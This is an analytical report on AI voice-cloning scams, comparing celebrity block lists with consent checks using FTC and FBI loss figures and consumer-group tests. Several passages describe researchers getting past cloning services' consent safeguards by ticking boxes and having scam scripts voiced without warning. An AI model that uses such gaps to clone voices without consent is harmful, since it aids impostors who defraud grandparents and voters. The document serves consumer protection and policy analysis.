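The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% in a year. These figures include any fraud in which somebody pretends to be someone else, whether or not they imitate a voice. Reports of scammers posing as government agencies rose 40%, partly because of text messages demanding unpaid road tolls.

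Axios found in March 2025 that the FTC had no specific data on voice cloning. NBC Miami also found little research on how often phone scams use AI audio, and noted that criminals were calling grandparents about invented emergencies before the technology existed.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gets a little closer, because it counts complaints in which victims mentioned AI. These made up 22,364 of about a million complaints and $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Four types of fraud are most relevant to voice cloning. In one of them, business email compromise, a criminal usually poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

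| Type of fraud | Whom the criminal may imitate | All reported losses | AI-linked losses | AI-linked complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A celebrity, chief executive or other trusted figure | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 4,356 |
| Business email compromise | A company's boss | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 135 |
| Confidence and romance | A lover, or a relative in distress | $929 million | $19 million | 626 |
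| Government impersonation | An official | $798 million | $7 million | 260 |

None of these rows separates cloned voices from other uses of AI. An AI-linked investment complaint may concern a fake video of a celebrity, or a chatbot that wrote the criminal's messages. The most relevant figure is the more than $5 million that victims reported losing in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. The FBI describes voice cloning in the same passage, but doesn't make clear whether all of that money went to callers who used cloned voices.

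The five million dollars reported lost to cloned-relative scams is less than 1% of the AI-linked losses, but the true figure is probably higher. A grandmother who hears a sobbing voice on the phone usually can't tell whether it comes from software or an accomplice, and the FBI believes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The figures also can't show whether the problem is growing, because the FBI's tables for older victims have no AI category for 2023 or 2024.

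People aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI-linked complaints but suffered 39% of the losses, or $352 million. That is about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. A small number of very large losses probably accounts for much of the difference. Quartz (2026) reports that losses of $100,000 or more made up 68% of the money this age group lost to fraud in the FTC's 2024 data.

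### How a celebrity's entry can protect someone else

Ordinary people also lose money to imitations of people they have never met. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, a summary of Consumer Reports' research, mentions a consumer who reportedly lost $690,000 after watching a deepfake endorsement. If a criminal needs a commercial service to imitate a celebrity's voice for such a video, putting that celebrity on a no-generate list protects everyone the video might have deceived.

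Investment scams that use cloned celebrity voices could cost victims more than calls from fake relatives. If these voices caused only 1% of AI-linked investment losses, they cost victims about $6 million, slightly more than the FBI's minimum figure for distress scams. Nobody knows the real share. Blocking the voices wouldn't prevent all of these losses, because criminals could invent a financial expert or put written claims next to a celebrity's photograph.

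A list gives less protection against fake officials. According to MeriTalk (2026), impostors have used AI-generated voice messages that claim to come from senior US officials to get into victims' personal accounts. A list could block a copy of a cabinet secretary's voice, but most people don't know what a cabinet secretary sounds like and might believe any confident speaker. A caller who says he is Mr Davis from the tax office isn't imitating a real person, so a list has no voice to block. When a clerk takes orders from a fake chief executive, the real one may be too little known outside the company to be on a list.

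The objection is therefore too broad if it means that lists benefit only the famous. It does hold for people whom an impostor deceives by imitating someone they know personally, as in Schildhorn's case.

### Reasons to list the famous first

One reason to begin with famous people is that hours of their speech are online. This put them at much greater risk when cloning required a lot of audio. It matters less now that 15 seconds can be enough, because a student who posts videos of himself has supplied far more than that. Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of the security firm McAfee, told Axios that people can't realistically erase their voices from the internet. The recordings make famous people easier to protect, since a company can compute their embeddings without asking for a sample. That helps explain why lists started with them, but it doesn't show that they need protection more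 than others.

A better reason to list public figures is that imitations of them can deceive more people. An impostor can play a fake president to thousands of voters, and other impostors can imitate the same president, so a single entry may prevent many deceptions. A fake grandson can fool only the few people who know the real one, so a list might need a thousand entries to stop a thousand such calls.

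But a president can also reach about as many people with a correction as the impostor reached with the lie. The grandson could correct the lie told in his name with one phone call, as Schildhorn's son did, if somebody thinks to call before the money is gone. Scammers try to prevent that call by demanding haste and secrecy.

Impersonation can also do irreversible harm in elections, since a person who stays home because of a fake call can't vote the next day. This is a reason to list candidates in the weeks before a vote, and it doesn't depend on sympathy for politicians, because the main victims are the voters. It may even be a reason to give obscure candidates priority over presidents, because a candidate for county sheriff can't easily get television coverage to deny a recording. It isn't a reason to list a film star, unless impostors are likely to use the star's voice to influence voters.

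The election argument is also weaker when listeners can tell that a clip is fake. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a mock advertisement in a voice that sounded just like Kamala Harris's, and people disagreed about whether it was obvious parody or dangerous deception.

Companies can also correctly argue that a matcher works best with a short list. By the earlier estimate, a matcher that wrongly blocks 1% of innocent uploads already misses about a fifth of copies with a list of 500, and would miss more with a longer one. This limits how many people a company can list, but the company still chooses who they are. It could replace some actors who would lose only a fee if imitated with people who have a documented reason to fear imitation, such as a woman whose former partner has already cloned her voice.

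### Could a service list everyone?

Listing everyone would answer the charge of favouritism, but matching would become too unreliable. By the bell-curve estimate, a service with an entry for each of roughly 340 million Americans would miss nearly nine in ten copies if it kept mistaken matches with other people's entries to 1% of uploads. That estimate extends the curve far beyond what researchers have measured, so the true figure could be quite different.

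If everyone were on the list, even a perfect matcher would block honest customers. A man who uploaded his own voice would match his own entry, and the service would refuse him. To let him through, the service would have to confirm that he is the person he matched. That is a consent check, which needs only a recording of him, not a database of the whole population.

The database would also carry the same risks as a shared registry, on a far larger scale. People who objected could avoid those risks only by staying out of the database and going without its protection.

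Voluntary enrolment would respect people's choice, but it would miss many of those whom impostors copy. YouTube asks for a government ID and a selfie video, and few students would go through something similar to prevent a scam call that may never come. A grandmother who might be fooled by a copy of her grandson's voice has more to lose than he does, but she can't enrol his voice for him. Some people, such as an immigrant who fears what the authorities might do with his data or a woman hiding from a violent husband, would have good reasons not to enrol.

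### Asking for consent every time

A consent check doesn't need a list of names. The service compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the person who is supposed to have agreed, so the check's error rates don't grow with the number of people it protects. At a threshold of 0.43 on the scale of the audiobook recordings, the check would reject about 5% of genuine speakers on their first attempt and accept about one in a thousand strangers who tried to pass in their natural voice.

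In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of whether six companies required any such evidence. The researchers tried to clone a staff member's voice from existing recordings with each company's product. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar statement, to confirm they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript required a spoken statement of consent, and Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time for the first clone. The researchers got around both requirements, though the clone from Resemble AI wasn't a compelling imitation.

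The results for ElevenLabs illustrate the complaint about fairness. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, the company blocked every attempt to clone the voices of five American and British politicians. Ten months later, it let researchers clone the voice of a consumer group's employee after they paid $5 and ticked a box.

The test had limits. It covered one person's voice and six companies, some of which didn't answer the researchers' questions. It established that an impostor could make a clone without the speaker's agreement, but not how many impostors do. Some of the products have also changed since:

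| Company | Evidence of consent in March 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box | The user's own confirmation for instant clones; a voice comparison for professional ones |
| Speechify | Ticked box | The company says it requires a consent record; a consumer group found no real verification |
| PlayHT | Ticked box | Closed at the end of 2025, after Meta bought the company |
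| Lovo | Ticked box | No later independent test seems to exist |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | No later independent test seems to exist |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | No later independent test seems to exist |

ElevenLabs uses its Voice CAPTCHA for "professional" clones, which require about half an hour of good audio. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* tells users to confirm that they have the right and consent to clone the voice, a process the company acknowledges "isn't as extensive". Fora Soft, a software developer, found in November 2026 that instant cloning was available from $6 a month. A scammer with a short clip of someone's grandson would choose the instant version, so the stronger check is missing where ordinary victims most need it.

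Speechify says that cloning a voice requires a consent record with the speaker's full name and email address, but the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports much weaker checks. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint, which is dated 27 July and addressed to the FTC and state attorneys general. They tried to clone the voices of one private person and one public figure who had not licensed his or her voice, and Speechify blocked neither attempt. The service showed them a script for the speaker to read but didn't check whether anyone had read it.

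The students then tested scripts based on known scams. In one, a panicked grandchild asks a grandmother for $5,000 in bail and begs her not to tell Mom and Dad. Speechify produced the audio without a warning. It also produced the message from the New Hampshire robocall in a voice cloned from one of Biden's speeches. The complaint gives only one side, and Speechify states its rule on a page about its developer service, which may work differently from the product the students used. Even under that rule, a name and an email address prove nothing unless the company contacts the person named.

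PlayHT no longer takes customers. *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Meta had confirmed buying PlayAI, the company behind PlayHT. The service shut down on 31 December 2025, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page by its competitor ElevenLabs.

Consent checks that require more than ticking a box can also fail, as Consumer Reports found with Descript and Resemble AI. A check has to establish that the right person is speaking now, which gets harder as synthetic speech improves. Impostors can also use services with weak checks to get past stronger checks elsewhere. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a stricter "voice consent gate", which allows cloning only when the speaker makes a new spoken statement of consent. Its developers describe it as one possible answer they are exploring.

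People who run cloning software on their own computers can avoid consent checks as easily as they can avoid lists. Claburn reported in The Register that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepted that open-source software complicates matters but still thought it worthwhile to push American companies to do better. Her argument is reasonable, because some impostors will use whatever is easiest.

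Consumer Reports also recommends that companies collect credit card details and flag harmful scripts. A service can't use a script filter to distinguish a real grandson's plea from a fake one, but it could use the filter to decide how much evidence of the speaker's consent to require. For example, it might accept a ticked consent box for a bedtime story but require a live reading from the speaker for a script that asks for bail money.

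### What consent checks cost

ElevenLabs says customers can make a professional clone only of their own voice, even if another person has agreed to be cloned. Fora Soft explains that the other person has to create and verify the clone on their own account and then share it. That works for a narrator and a publisher, but not for an archivist who wants a museum exhibit to read a dead poet's letters in the poet's voice. The poet's heirs might agree, but ElevenLabs would need staff to check who they are and what they can permit. If the voice belongs to an unnamed farmer on a tape from the 1930s, there may be nobody who can give permission.

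A universal consent rule would restrict satirists more than a list would, because it lets everyone veto the cloning of their own voice. With a list, a comedian who wants to mock the local mayor can clone his voice on a service whose list omits him, if the law and the service's terms allow it. Under a consent rule, the mayor would have to read out a consent statement, and few mayors would do that to help someone mock them. A company could exempt parody, but it would then have to judge whether a script was parody, and an impostor could claim to be joking.

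People who have lost their voice may have the most to gain from cloning, and a consent check can shut them out. Voice CAPTCHA requires the user to read a text aloud within a limited time, so someone who can no longer speak after a stroke will fail. People with a slowly progressing disease can record and verify their voices in advance, but those who lose their speech suddenly have only old videos. The young patient in OpenAI's account, whose doctors used a recording from a school project, might also have needed an exception.

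A hospital or speech therapist could vouch for such patients. Impostors could forge a hospital letter, so the company would have to contact the hospital directly and record who may use the clone. This takes longer than ticking a box, but a patient who expects to use the voice for years can probably wait a few days.

### Four cases compared

A company can run a list, a consent check or both. The choice has different effects on the four people below.

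| Whose voice | List only | Consent check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Blocked if the matcher recognises the sample | Blocked unless the impostor defeats the check | The impostor has to get past two safeguards; satirists are shut out too |
| Voice actor | Usually copied freely, because few are listed | Strangers blocked; her own licensed clones allowed | Little added protection unless she asks to be listed, and then her licensed clones need an exemption |
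| Grandchild in a scam | Copied freely | Blocked unless the impostor defeats the check | No added protection |
| Patient restoring a lost voice | Allowed, unless the voice resembles a listed one | Refused if the patient can't speak, unless staff make an exception | Two possible reasons for refusal |

The list protects only the people on it. In the earlier estimate, it misses 21% of copies of a head of state. If impostors also defeat the consent check in 10% of attempts, an invented figure, and the two failures are independent, an impostor copying the head of state gets past both safeguards in 2.1% of attempts. The list does not stop anyone from copying the grandson, so an impostor succeeds in every attempt without the consent check and in 10% of attempts with it.

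A company that already has a list would therefore protect the grandson far more by adding a consent check than by adding names. The list is still worth having for a head of state, because it cuts the impostor's chances from 10% to 2.1%. The real benefit could be smaller, because someone who can defeat one safeguard may also be good at defeating the other.

Voice actors are more exposed to cloning than most people who aren't famous, because their work puts clean recordings of their voices in public. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used Without Consent in Sexually Explicit Content* (2023) describes an actor who found an AI version of her voice in a sexually suggestive scene on TikTok and called the experience "violating". A working consent check could have stopped whoever made the clone with ElevenLabs' software, but a list of politicians and celebrities probably would not have included the actor.

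Lists and consent checks screen what customers upload, so neither helps when an actor accuses the company itself of cloning a voice. *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices* (Pappas, 2024) reported that two audiobook narrators had sued ElevenLabs, alleging that it cloned their voices without consent and offered the results to customers as "Bella" and "Adam". An actor in that position has to rely on the courts, or on a rule that makes companies prove where their stock voices came from.

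A consent check protects the grandson only if the impostor can't easily find a service without one. His family can also agree on a code word, as Grobman recommends. This works whatever software the caller uses, and even against a human mimic, but the grandmother has to remember to ask for the word while someone who sounds like her grandson is crying on the phone.

The patient is the only one of the four who wants the service to make the clone. A list would wrongly block only about 1% of people like her, while a strict consent check would always block her if she can't speak. If the company accepts her hospital's evidence that the voice in the old video is hers, it can use the same evidence to override a false match with somebody on the list.
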